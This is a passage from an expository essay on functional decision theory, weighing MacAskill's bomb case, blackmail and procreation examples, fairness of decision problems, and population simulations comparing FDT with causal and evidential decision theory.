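Taking Left is the better policy if the cost of death, divided by 10²⁴, is less than $100. That holds for any cost below $10²⁶, about a trillion times the world's annual output. If the agent values her life at $10 million, taking Left has an expected cost of a thousandth of a trillionth of a cent. An agent who thinks burning to death is infinitely bad would prefer Right, but to be consistent, she would also have to refuse to cross a road to collect $100.

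FDT would still recommend taking Left if the predictor erred as often as once in a million. The same agent would then expect to lose $10 by the policy of taking Left, compared with $100 for taking Right. Among a billion such agents, about a thousand would burn, a loss of $10 billion at $10 million each, while the others would save almost $100 billion between them. People routinely accept risks like this, but they do so before they know who the victims are.

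Both sides can accept this arithmetic. It settles which policy an agent would want to have when the predictor runs the simulation. A CDT agent would bind herself in advance to take Left if she could, just as she would bind herself to one-box in Newcomb's problem. The two sides disagree about what she should do if she made no commitment and the bomb is now in front of her. The odds in the table describe her situation when the simulation was run, and the dispute is over whether they still bear on her choice.

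### What does the simulation see?

FDT's advice depends on what the predictor shows the simulated agent, which MacAskill does not state. Wei Dai, whose updateless theory was a forerunner of FDT, pointed this out in a comment on MacAskill's post. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, she takes it because it is free. The predictor should then predict Left for every sensible agent, so a sensible agent finds a bomb only when the predictor makes its one mistake in a trillion trillion. The predictor never simulated her response to a bomb, so nothing in the past depends on that response. Dai's theory, like CDT and EDT, then recommends Right, and he presumes that FDT does too.

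It may seem more natural for the simulated agent to see whatever the real one will see. What the real one will see depends on the prediction, so the predictor has to look for a prediction that will come true once the boxes are set up to match it. If the agent simply avoids bombs, either prediction will come true. If the predictor expects Left, Left is empty and she takes it. If the predictor expects Right, Left holds a bomb and she pays $100 for Right. A commenter on *The omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, a 2023 post by Heighn, a blogger who defends FDT, notes that the predictor then decides whether she loses the $100. A kind predictor would expect Left, so she would pay nothing and face no risk of death.

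If an agent would take Left despite the bomb, the predictor can't make a prediction of Right come true by planting one. The value of this policy depends on the probability, q, that the predictor would plant a bomb for an agent who avoids bombs. Avoiding bombs has an expected cost of q × $100. If the agent's life is valued at $10 million and the error rate is the original one, taking Left is the better policy whenever q is above 10⁻¹⁹. An agent would therefore do better to avoid the bomb only if they were almost certain that the predictor wouldn't plant one for a bomb-avoider.

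The note complicates the case further. A commenter on Heighn's (2025) *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* counts eight possible policies instead of two, because the agent might find no note, a note predicting Left, or a note predicting Right. If the predictor hardly ever leaves a note, and the notes are truthful, the best policy is to take Left unless a note reports a bomb, and then to take Right. An FDT agent with this policy saves $100 nearly every time and does not burn when the note appears.

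All of these escapes rely on loose wording, which a critic can tighten. Transparent Newcomb avoids the trouble by fixing what the predicted agent sees. In the bomb case, the equivalent rule is that the predictor shows a simulated agent a bomb and a note, and plants a real bomb only if the simulated agent takes Right. Every agent has a definite response to that scene, even one who always does the opposite of what a note predicts, so the circularity disappears. Under this rule FDT recommends Left, and MacAskill's objection is as strong as he intended. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who commented on MacAskill's draft, and Heighn both accept that FDT takes Left and argue that Left is correct.

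### Should a problem come with its odds?

Demski argues that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a reliable way of putting agents into it. He calls this the problem's "construction", and he would judge agents by how well they do across all the cases it can produce. MacAskill's description includes an error rate, so its construction must also produce the far more common cases in which the predictor is right. Agents who take Left do best across all these cases together.

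On this view, MacAskill's case differs from a simple choice between burning and paying $100. If there were no predictor and an agent knew only that Left would kill her and Right would cost her $100, FDT would recommend Right. A CDT or EDT agent treats the two cases alike, because how she came to face the choice does not affect her calculation.

Demski also puts the dispute in terms of game theory, where the story is a tree that starts before the prediction and branches out to every possible ending. An FDT agent picks the strategy with the best expected result from the root. A CDT agent also requires her strategy to be the best from every later point she might reach, a condition called subgame-optimality. Taking Left is best from the root but disastrous from the branch with the bomb.

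To Demski, MacAskill's complaint sounds like that of a gambler who accepted a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, lost, and then called the bet irrational. A MIRI employee who comments as Vaniver and edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* compares the agent to passengers on a plane that crashed, whom nobody calls foolish for boarding. Heighn, a self-described newcomer to the field, quoted the plane comparison in the post *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) and added that people who take Left virtually never face a bomb.

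But the gambler has already lost and the passengers cannot get off, while the agent can still take Right for $100. She is more like a traveller at the gate who learns that this particular plane will crash. Any traveller would stay behind, and that would not show that flying is a bad idea in general. An FDT defender can answer that this comparison leaves out the feature FDT relies on. The predictor plants bombs for exactly those people who would avoid them, whereas planes do not become more dangerous for people who would refuse to board a doomed one.

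Demski's requirement also does not explain why an agent should judge her act by the odds at the start of the process. A critic can agree that every problem has a construction and still think that she should use everything she has learned since. Vaniver acknowledges this gap and says that giving weight to situations the agent knows she is not in needs a more compelling justification than it has received.

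One commenter on Heighn's 2021 post tries to fill the gap by denying that the scene with the bomb has to be real. A decision function, like a computer program, has a definite output for every input, including inputs it never receives, and predictors use those outputs. On this view, if an agent takes Left, the scene with the bomb exists almost entirely as something the predictor considered, so she should not take it for granted that she is living through it. Another commenter replied that whatever is happening to an agent is real, and that if she has to doubt something, she should doubt the story about the predictor before she doubts her own eyes.

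This reply is persuasive when applied to actual people, who could never have good evidence for an error rate of one in a trillion trillion. If more than 1 in 100,000 such scenes were pranks or murders unrelated to how the victim would choose, an agent who valued her life at $10 million would do better with a policy of taking Right, even judged by the odds before she saw the boxes. FDT recommends Left only to someone extraordinarily confident that the story is true.

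### Might the agent be the simulation?

In 2021 Heighn granted that the agent knows the bomb is there and could save her life by paying. By 2025 Heighn was arguing instead that, although FDT recommends Left, the agent does not take it in the full knowledge that she will burn. On this account, the predictor simulated her and the simulated agent saw the same things, so she cannot tell whether she is the real agent or the simulated one. If she is the simulated one, taking Left harms nobody and spares the real agent the $100.

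Heighn illustrates this with two identical rooms. Someone tosses a fair coin, puts you to sleep in one room or the other depending on the result, and gives you a pill that makes you forget. When you wake, you may take a box that holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. You should take it, because its expected value is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Asking whether you should take it given that the coin landed tails would be pointless, because you can't know that. Heighn thinks MacAskill makes the same mistake when he asks what to do given that the bomb is real.

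The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because the agent's chance of being the simulation depends on what she will do. If she is sure to take Right, both the real agent and the simulated one will see a bomb, so she is equally likely to be either. Taking Left would then save $100 at a 50% risk of burning, so she should take Right even if she cares about the other as much as about herself. If she is sure to take Left, the real agent will almost never see a bomb, so anyone who sees one is almost certainly the simulation and Left is the better choice. Ordinary causal reasoning therefore supports whichever choice she already expects to make, so it gives someone who expects to take Right no reason to switch to Left.

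Dai had raised another difficulty in 2019. Many people care about themselves in a way they would not care about an exact copy. Such a person will reason that if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, because the simulation will end as soon as she chooses. If she is real, Left will burn her, so she should take Right. Dai's theory cannot give her this answer, because it ranks whole histories of the world and cannot represent a preference about which person in a history she is. He considers this a real problem for a theory of human choice, since humans plausibly have such preferences, but not for designing an AI, which nobody has any reason to make selfish in this way.

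Another commenter objected that even this selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to take Left. Dai agreed, but said this person could reply that she had made no binding commitment and that Right was now the rational choice. Dai was not sure how to answer her unless someone could show that her kind of selfishness was a mistake. This is a considerable concession from Dai, whose theory FDT was meant to generalise.

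Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who is sympathetic to the rationality community and leans towards CDT, restated the case against FDT in June 2026 in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He says he may be too junior to count as a philosopher. He makes the same point about self-interest, and also argues that he would know he was not the simulation, because he knows he is conscious and a critic can stipulate that the simulation is not. This second argument is open to dispute. If the agent could tell herself apart from the simulation and acted on the difference, the simulation would not reliably predict what she does. Some people also hold that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must itself be conscious.

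A critic can avoid that dispute by supposing, as a commenter on Heighn's 2025 post suggests, that instead of simulating the agent, the predictor analyses her brain and deduces what she will do. She then cannot be a simulation, so Heighn's defence no longer applies, but FDT still recommends Left because the deduction depends on her decision function. Where the defence does apply, it is just as useful to a CDT agent as to an FDT agent, as Neal's argument about the opaque box shows.

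### Other choices that break the principle

Several people replied to MacAskill by pointing out other actions that Guaranteed Payoffs rules out, such as Parfit's hitchhiker paying her driver once she is safe in the city. A driver who could read people perfectly would then leave anyone who follows the principle stranded in the desert, even though nothing in the story is uncertain. Commenters added that a person who always followed the principle could not make credible promises, and that a country that followed it could not deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate.

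Vaniver offers a cleaner example, a bet on a fair coin with a good predictor. If the agent calls the toss correctly, she wins $2, but the predictor pays only if it predicted that she would have paid had she lost. If she calls it wrongly, she owes $1, but nobody will make her pay. The bet has no other effect on her life. If she loses, Guaranteed Payoffs implies that she should back out, since paying would just leave her a dollar poorer. But people who would back out never win anything, while people who would pay gain 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average.

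The bet has the same structure as the bomb case, but it is neither gruesome nor rare. Half of the people who take it seriously will pay a dollar for nothing, and many readers will think they should pay. If those readers are right, Guaranteed Payoffs cannot be a basic constraint on every decision theory.

MacAskill could reply by accepting that it is rational for the loser to keep her dollar, even though she would have done better as the sort of person who pays. He says much the same about the hitchhiker, so the example does not show that his view is inconsistent. He could also reply that people who favour paying are thinking of someone who cares about keeping her word. Guaranteed Payoffs allows such a person to pay, because she would also lose something by walking away. Testing the principle requires imagining an agent who cares only about the money, and it is much less obvious that she should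 pay.

The examples also differ in whether the agent has benefited from her policy. The hitchhiker is alive because she is the kind of person who pays. The loser of the coin toss and the agent with the bomb have gained nothing, because their policies would have helped them only in cases that did not happen. Someone could therefore pay the driver and still take Right, on the principle that people should pay for benefits they have received. Neither FDT nor CDT includes that principle, but it fits many people's reactions better than either theory does.

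### The leg

An example from Bentham's Bulldog also tests that principle. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor that is 99.9% accurate simulates each person to find out whether she would painfully cut off her own leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. It wakes only the people who would. Waking is very good for them. Thirty years later, a woman who was woken must decide whether to cut off her leg.

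By the odds beforehand, she should cut off her leg. If waking is worth W to her and the leg is worth L, a policy of cutting is worth 0.999 × (W − L), while a policy of refusing is worth 0.001 × W. Cutting is better whenever W is more than about 1.001 times L. Under FDT, she should therefore cut off her leg if she would even slightly prefer a waking life without it to sleeping forever. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is crazy, because she is already awake and nothing she does now can make her more likely to have woken.

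The leg case is in one way harder for FDT than the bomb. Heighn could say that people who take Left almost never meet a bomb, but people who follow FDT in the leg case nearly always wake and then lose a leg. Unlike the agent in front of the bomb, they have received the benefit they get in exchange for their loss. An FDT defender can point out that nearly all the people who would have refused to give up a leg are still asleep.

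The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, except that the agent loses a leg instead of $1,000 and there is no driver she might owe it to. It therefore challenges anyone who uses the hitchhiker to support FDT. If the hitchhiker should pay because she owes the driver, her case is about morality and doesn't support FDT. If she should pay because an accurate predictor saved her on the basis of that choice, the agent in this case should cut off her leg for the same reason. Some FDT defenders accept that she should. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* (2023), the same blogger, writing as omnizoid, described a predictor who creates only people who will cut off their legs once they exist. Heighn agreed that FDT agents would do it, because otherwise they would not exist, and said that their decision procedure also makes the choice earlier,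 in the predictor's head. omnizoid replied that people make decisions only after they exist, when their chance of not existing is zero.

### Judging the branch or the policy

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 post by someone who claims to be "just barely" a published academic decision theorist, compares the bomb case to ransomware. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100. If the company refuses, it suffers a large loss, but the criminal also wastes effort and attracts police attention. The criminal therefore attacks only companies that he expects to pay. A company with a firm policy of refusing is almost never attacked, but if the criminal misjudges it, it refuses and takes the loss. The post treats both this loss and the agent's death in the bomb case as acceptable consequences of a good policy.

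The comparison makes taking Left look less strange, but some of its appeal comes from a reason that MacAskill removed from his case. Companies refuse ransoms partly to discourage future attacks, and the last person in the universe has none to discourage. Without that reason, the company's refusal seems nearly as pointless as the agent's death, unless one already believes that the earlier prediction gives her a reason to take Left.

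According to the post, critics look at the branch the agent has reached, defenders look at her policy across all the branches, and the word "rational" does not settle who is correct. This is also why Guaranteed Payoffs cannot decide the dispute. The principle applies to an agent who knows which branch she is in, and it ranks her acts by what they bring her in that branch, so anyone who accepts it has already rejected FDT. Likewise, anyone who judges agents by the whole construction, as Demski does, has already rejected the verdict that CDT and EDT give.

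The bomb case is therefore a disagreement about what the agent should do, but such a disagreement can still count against a theory. Philosophers often reject a general theory because of what it implies about a single case, and Yudkowsky and Soares use the same method against CDT and EDT. How much this case counts against FDT depends on how many people share MacAskill's verdict and why. Demski does not find it implausible to take Left, and another commenter, who is not a decision theorist, had the intuition that one should take the bomb. Yet another commenter suspected that people react badly to any tiny chance of a horrible death, and proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. FDT would then have the agent pay $1,000 when she could have paid $100. That still looks like a mistake to anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs, but it looks much less absurd, so some of the force of MacAskill's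 example must come from the prospect of burning to death.

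## Do people who follow the theory end up better off?

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer FDT mainly because agents who follow it get more of what they want, not because of reactions to single examples such as the bomb. They propose to judge decision theories by the utility that agents achieve. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, they imagine hearing that a beloved daughter has adopted FDT. They think a supporter of any theory would welcome the news, because FDT agents get more out of life. They add that if a rival were the correct theory of rationality, a loving parent might have to hide the textbooks that teach it.

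Causal decision theorists have long replied that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that someone could design a problem to reward any rule, even a silly one like picking whichever act comes first in the alphabet. That rule would do very well against a predictor who enriched exactly the people who followed it. But we already know that the rule is bad, because it does badly almost everywhere else, whereas the rationality of one-boxing is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that Newcomb's predictor differs from one who rewards the alphabet rule, because she looks only at which boxes people will take and does not care how they decide.

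### Fair problems

No theory can win in every possible problem, so Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. A problem in which a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to followers of EDT is unfair, because the payment depends on the agent's theory rather than her behaviour. A problem in which the mind reader pays people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem is also unfair, because the payment depends on behaviour in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares report that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

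Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot yet define precisely what makes a decision problem fair. In a footnote, they imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. The FDT agent always loses this game, while CDT and EDT agents may win it. Although the punisher responds only to what people do, Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair to the FDT agent. They would compare her score with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of herself, but they know of no general method for matching the copy to the agent in this way.

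In his referee report, Schwarz asked what kind of dependence defines a fair problem, one whose outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. If evidential dependence counts, he argued, EDT will often do better than FDT. If only causal dependence counts, Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the payoff depends partly on what is in a box the agent cannot affect. Schwarz could vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents earn more in many fair problems over the long run, but he thought it was tailored to FDT.

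In a later post, *Newcomb's Revenge* (2022), Schwarz describes a demon who tries to find out what people would do in Newcomb's problem. The demon puts a million in the opaque box for those who would two-box and leaves it empty for those who would one-box. FDT agents therefore do worse. Schwarz thinks this demon is no more far-fetched than the original predictor, and that nobody can say which of the two a person is more likely to meet.

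A commenter replying to a similar example by omnizoid gave a partial answer. If the demon works by simulating people in Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent who knows about her should take both boxes in that problem, because the demon's prize (a billion dollars in omnizoid's version) is larger than the predictor's. So FDT agents need not lose to a demon who cares only about behaviour, provided they know how likely they are to meet her. They will still lose to a demon who punishes them for following FDT, but followers of any other theory would also lose to a demon who punished them for following it.

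### What does "more utility" mean?

MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares use "getting the most utility" in several senses, and argues that FDT's victory is doubtful on each.

When proponents of FDT say that its followers do better, they most often seem to mean utility over a lifetime. The best theory for a lifetime depends on what the world is like. In a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, MacAskill would want his daughter to follow any other theory. Even in a world with ordinary predictors, if he could see what was in the opaque box and she could not, he would hope that she took both boxes. The daughter example works best for a parent who chooses what to teach her before anyone has made a prediction about her. MacAskill adds that the most useful method for a human being would not be CDT, EDT or FDT, because no brain can carry out their calculations from moment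 to moment, and that he is glad to use rough rules himself.

Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes judge how well an agent does by its average result when it faces the same problem repeatedly. MacAskill expects similar difficulties with this measure, including deciding where each round starts. If every round of Parfit's hitchhiker starts in the desert, agents who pay do far better than agents who refuse. If every round starts in the city, agents who refuse finish $1,000 ahead each time.

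A third sense is expected utility, but the three theories disagree about how to calculate it. CDT's formula gives two-boxing the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, and EDT's formula gives refraining the higher expected utility in the smoking lesion problem. The claim that FDT agents do best in expectation therefore assumes a particular formula.

Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes count what an agent would get in situations other than her own. They say she should take the act with the best imagined results, even when this means a poor result given what she has observed. MacAskill does not see why she should care about worlds she is not in. He adds that CDT and EDT could also do well on this measure, depending on which worlds one may include.

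### The avocado and the hummus

Demski, commenting on a draft of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, said that FDT was meant to win on prior expected utility. MacAskill found it striking that the FDT paper never mentioned this, and he offered a counterexample. Someone choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich used to think she preferred avocado, but she has since tasted both and has evidence that she prefers hummus. MacAskill says that avocado is the better choice by her earlier probabilities and that FDT would recommend it, although she should obviously take the hummus.

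Demski replied that this misdescribes the measure, which ranks policies that can depend on what the agent has learned. Suppose that before tasting, the agent was 70% confident that she preferred avocado, and that she values the sandwich she prefers at $10 and the other at $6. Always taking avocado is worth 0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × $6 = $8.80, while taking whichever one she turns out to prefer is worth $10. Under the better policy, she therefore takes the hummus once she learns that she prefers it, which is also the common-sense choice.

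The example fails because her choice after tasting has no bearing on anything that happened earlier. In such cases, choosing the best policy in advance and choosing the best act after learning the facts always give the same answer. They can differ when somebody has already responded to a prediction of what she would do on learning those facts. This is why Demski's measure gives ordinary advice about lunch but departs from it in the bomb case, where someone has acted on such a prediction.

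Demski conceded that Yudkowsky and Soares had "dropped the ball" by not including a simple setting in which their claim was exact. He suggested using the kind of game tree he had applied to the bomb case. Each payoff in such a tree depends only on the path taken, not on the agent's reasons for acting, so the tree cannot represent unfair problems, and the best policy is well defined. However, a theory that tells agents to follow the policy with the highest prior expected utility will do best on that measure by definition, so its success is not independent evidence that it is right.

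He also has an argument that does not depend on this measure. If CDT and EDT agents could choose a decision procedure for later problems, he says, they would often choose FDT over their own, whereas an FDT agent would keep hers. This is awkward for the older theories, though a CDT agent can answer, as in the bomb case, that she would switch only to influence predictions that nobody has made yet.

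### Blackmail for a dollar

Schwarz tests the argument from utility with a blackmail case. An agent has done something that would ruin her if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, and the agent is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing will not discourage future blackmailers. Schwarz says of course she should pay. Under FDT she should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant, since she is already being blackmailed.

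Whether FDT advises refusing to pay depends on the sums involved and the blackmailer's error rate. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, ruin would cost the agent $1,000,000, and the blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay. An agent whose policy is to pay will almost certainly be threatened, so she loses about $1. An agent whose policy is to refuse will be threatened only by mistake, so her expected loss is the error rate multiplied by $1,000,000. Refusing is therefore cheaper only if the error rate is below about one in a million. At one in ten million, refusing has an expected cost of 10 cents. At one in 100,000, it costs $10, and an FDT agent would pay.

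A reader named James made this point on Schwarz's blog in October 2022 and called Schwarz's failure to allow for it a major mistake. Schwarz replied that there is still a possible blackmailer, highly but not perfectly reliable, whom FDT tells the agent to refuse. He is right, and one possible case is enough for his purpose. But the blackmailer has to be almost superhumanly accurate, which may explain why the advice seems wrong. Nobody has met such a person, and with these stakes FDT recommends giving any real blackmailer the dollar.

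In a less lopsided version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a blackmailer writes a computer program that will publish secrets damaging to both herself and the agent, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 will stop it. The blackmailer runs it only if she expects the agent to pay. If she wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent would pay if the error rate were "0.011%", but this must be a slip, because by their own arithmetic paying is cheaper only above 0.1%. A rate of 0.11% would fit.

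### A miserable father

Schwarz's next case, Procreation, is about a man deciding whether to have a child, with no blackmailer or demon involved. He is sure that having a child would make his life miserable, though he would much rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If he follows FDT himself, he reasons that if the function had returned "no child", his father might well have stayed childless and he would never have been born, so he has the child. A man who follows CDT treats his own existence as settled, stays childless and has a much better life.

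Suppose a man values a childless life at 100, a miserable life with a child at 80, and never existing at 0. If there is an even chance that he would not have existed had the function returned "no child", that output is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. The output "child" is worth 80, so FDT recommends having one. But anyone making this choice is already alive, so a CDT follower who stays childless gets 100, while an FDT follower who has a child gets 80.

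Heighn, as quoted by omnizoid, calls the procreation case unfair. Heighn argues that because the father follows FDT by stipulation, FDT agents are punished for the theory they follow and cannot do better than procreate. omnizoid replies that they could do better by following CDT. Heighn answers that the agent is choosing whether to have a child, not which theory to follow.

The case resembles the game with the copied agent, because the father runs FDT whoever his son turns out to be. To treat the theories alike, one could give each son a father who follows the son's own theory. CDT fathers would then stay childless, and many of their sons would never exist. If half of the CDT sons are missing and count as zeros, the CDT sons average 50 and the FDT sons 80. If only sons who exist count, the CDT sons average 100. Changing the father therefore removes one unfairness but leaves open whether the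 average should include people who were never born. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation.

Schwarz worked out another example of this kind with a commenter on his blog. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20, and on Friday she asks him to give back $9, though she can't make him. She had read Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and worked out that FDT would tell him to return the money, which amused her so much that she paid him $20 instead of $10. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the $9, because he associates returning it with ending up with $11 and keeping it with having been paid only $10. If he follows CDT, he keeps the whole $20. The commenter considered the case fair by any normal standard because Alice does not know which theory Fred follows. Yet she too bases her payment on FDT's output, even when Fred follows another theory.

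### Making bad outcomes impossible

In January 2019 another reader, artifax, argued that nearly all of Schwarz's examples are contradictory if the predictions in them are perfect. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never threatens someone who would refuse, so nobody can receive the threat and then refuse. In Procreation, each father would need a father who had reasoned the same way, going back forever. A first father whose existence did not depend on this choice would have had no reason to make himself miserable by having a child, so he would have had no descendants.

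artifax drew on an argument by Soares that MIRI published in 2017 under the title *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*. Soares claimed that "all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions". Suppose a program can take $1 or $100 and always takes the larger sum. Given its code, the statement "this program takes $1" is contradictory. In Soares's view, that is how a decision secures a good outcome, because a good program is one that could not have produced the bad act. The same reasoning can be applied to a perfect blackmailer. If an agent's function returns "refuse" on receiving a threat, then the statement "she receives a threat" contradicts the description of the blackmailer. If it returns "pay", the threat is consistent, and she is likely to receive it. An FDT agent who imagines herself reading the letter therefore refuses, which ensures that no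 such letter is ever sent.

Demski pointed out in his comments on MacAskill's post that some problems cannot be set up for agents who follow certain theories. He counts it as a point in favour of a theory when the theory rules out bad situations.

The argument explains why FDT agents don't regard refusal as self-sacrifice, but it depends on perfect prediction. Schwarz replied that the predictors in all his examples can be wrong, so an FDT agent can be blackmailed by mistake and ruined when she refuses. artifax had anticipated this reply and said that such mistakes would be rare, so FDT agents would still do better overall. Schwarz agreed that, on average across a population, purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents, but he did not think this average was the right test of a theory of rational choice. He preferred to ask which theory gives better results across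 a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them. CDT usually does better by that test, though he admitted he could not prove his test was the better one.

### Can any measure be neutral?

The table compares average results for FDT and CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is right 99% of the time, and in the $1 blackmail case, where the blackmailer errs once in ten million predictions.

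| Who is included | FDT agents | CDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who enters Newcomb's problem | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Only those for whom box B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Only those for whom box B is empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Everyone whose secret the blackmailer knows | −$0.10 | −$1 |
| Only those whom she threatens | −$1,000,000 | −$1 |

In Newcomb's problem, CDT agents get $1,000 more than FDT agents whose box has the same contents, whether full or empty. They still do far worse overall, because 99% of them have an empty box while 99% of FDT agents have a full one. Both sides accept these figures but disagree, as in the bomb case, about whether to judge an agent within her own situation or across all those she might have faced. Each comparison depends on an answer to that question, so neither is a neutral test.

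Success cannot be part of the definition of rationality either. omnizoid points out that a demon could torture only very rational people, who would then be better off being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares accept a version of this point when they exclude unfair problems. They insist only that ordinary bad luck or persecution differs from a case in which the agent could have been rich just by being predictably willing to take one box.

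The two sides nearly agree about how to design an agent that will earn as much as possible over its lifetime. Schwarz imagines an engineer with this goal and agrees that the engineer should consider which problems the agent's dispositions will lead it into. In a world with many predictors and few demons who persecute FDT agents, the engineer might well build something that behaves like an FDT agent. But Schwarz does not accept that the best agent to build always chooses rationally. This disagreement is about whether a theory of choice should judge acts or dispositions.

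### A population of rival theories

Noah Topper of the University of Central Florida tried to answer this question with a simulation. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* describes a simulated population in which agents who earn more are more likely to be copied and agents who earn less are more likely to die. In each generation, 1% of the population reproduces, 1% dies, and another 0.1% switches to a random type.

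The first game is a prisoner's dilemma played by 10,000 agents, who meet in random pairs 100 times per generation. Two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A third of the agents always cooperate, a third follow FDT, and a third always defect, which is what CDT recommends in a single game. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal that identifies the other's type correctly 90% of the time.

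On these numbers, an FDT agent cooperates when the signal indicates that the other player also follows FDT, and defects otherwise. She thinks that two FDT agents who receive the same signal must make the same choice, so cooperating is worth the risk. In the first generation, FDT agents earn an average of 6.8, CDT agents 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. FDT agents go on to dominate the population, as they do in all six runs with random payoffs. They can also take over a population that starts with a large majority of CDT agents, but only because of mutation. Without it, CDT agents continue to outnumber them by about nine to one, since FDT agents rarely meet each other. If the signal is right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defect and do no better than CDT agents. They begin to dominate at an accuracy of about 65%.

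Topper's second game is transparent Newcomb, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. An FDT agent expects 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 per round, while a CDT agent expects 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. FDT agents take over so quickly that the population after 200 generations is nearly the same even if everyone starts out following CDT. When Topper drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT agents quickly dominated in three of six runs.

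In the third game, each player guesses a number between 0 and 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess. The population starts with equal numbers of random guessers, CDT agents and FDT agents. In the first round, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and CDT agents guess 23.68. The population later settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. This result is weak evidence about CDT, because Topper programmed his CDT agents to ignore other CDT agents when they estimate the average. CDT doesn't require this, since an agent can predict other people's guesses while believing that her own has no effect on them. Topper acknowledges that his model of CDT agents is "rather shallow" here, though he doubts that CDT agents could model one another perfectly.

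The results of the first two games are more reliable, but they follow almost directly from the payoffs. Topper counts everything that happens to agents of each type, including the effects of other people's predictions. Schwarz had already granted that selfish FDT agents often do better by that count. The simulation shows that the advantage does not require a perfect predictor and disappears when agents cannot predict one another well. It does not show that the average over a population is the right standard for judging a choice.

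### A policymaker's standard

Sjölander, who had complained that decision theorists never define "better", judges a theory by the average payoff if a policymaker could make everyone follow it. For Newcomb's problem, he calculates this as x times the probability of two-boxing, plus z times the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing, where x is the small prize and z the large one. Enforcing a theory can change both probabilities, so the measure counts an influence on the predictor that CDT's formula leaves out, because that formula includes only the effects of the act.

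Sjölander proves two general results, assuming that people's beliefs are correct, at least the ones their theory makes them use, and that a theory affects people's payoffs only through the acts it leads them to choose. The first is that CDT does at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same advice, including EDT. The second is that CDT can do worse than his own proposal, "personal decision theory", on which each agent should maximise her own payoff rather than the population's average. Suppose that smoking would make 60% of people happy and the other 40% unhappy, and that not smoking would do the reverse. If everyone follows CDT, they all smoke, and 60% are happy. If everyone follows personal decision theory, each person does what suits her and everyone is happy, provided they all know exactly how smoking would affect them.

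The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem, because the theory a person follows can also affect the prediction. EDT and FDT can therefore do better than CDT there. In the smoking lesion problem, FDT gives the same advice as CDT, so the two would earn the same. Among these three theories, FDT would therefore come first or tie for first in both problems, provided that the predictor responds strongly enough to people's theories. This matches what Yudkowsky and Soares claimed for FDT, on a measure that Sjölander did not design to favour it.

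Sjölander's assumption that the predictor treats theories the same if they give the same advice is close to a formal version of Yudkowsky and Soares's notion of fairness, since it excludes anyone who punishes people for their reasoning. He also shows that a theory that sometimes randomises may do better than all of these. If a predictor always forecasts whichever act is more likely, people who two-box 49% of the time will always find the large prize and will earn $490 more on average than people who always one-box. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this as advice to policymakers and still say that a person standing in front of the boxes is choosing an act, not a theory for the whole population.

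### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz accepts that people who refuse blackmail and cooperate with their twins often do well, and that evolution might favour them. But he thinks we can also produce such people by keeping CDT and changing what they care about. An agent who is too proud to submit would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer, and if people can tell this, few will try to blackmail her. An agent in the twin dilemma who values her twin's money as much as her own will cooperate whatever the twin does, because cooperating raises their combined payoff from $1,001,000 to $2,000,000 if the twin cooperates and from $2,000 to $1,001,000 if the twin defects. Schwarz would build a successful agent for a world like ours by giving a CDT agent concern for others. He refers readers to Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for fuller accounts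 of how such motives help people.

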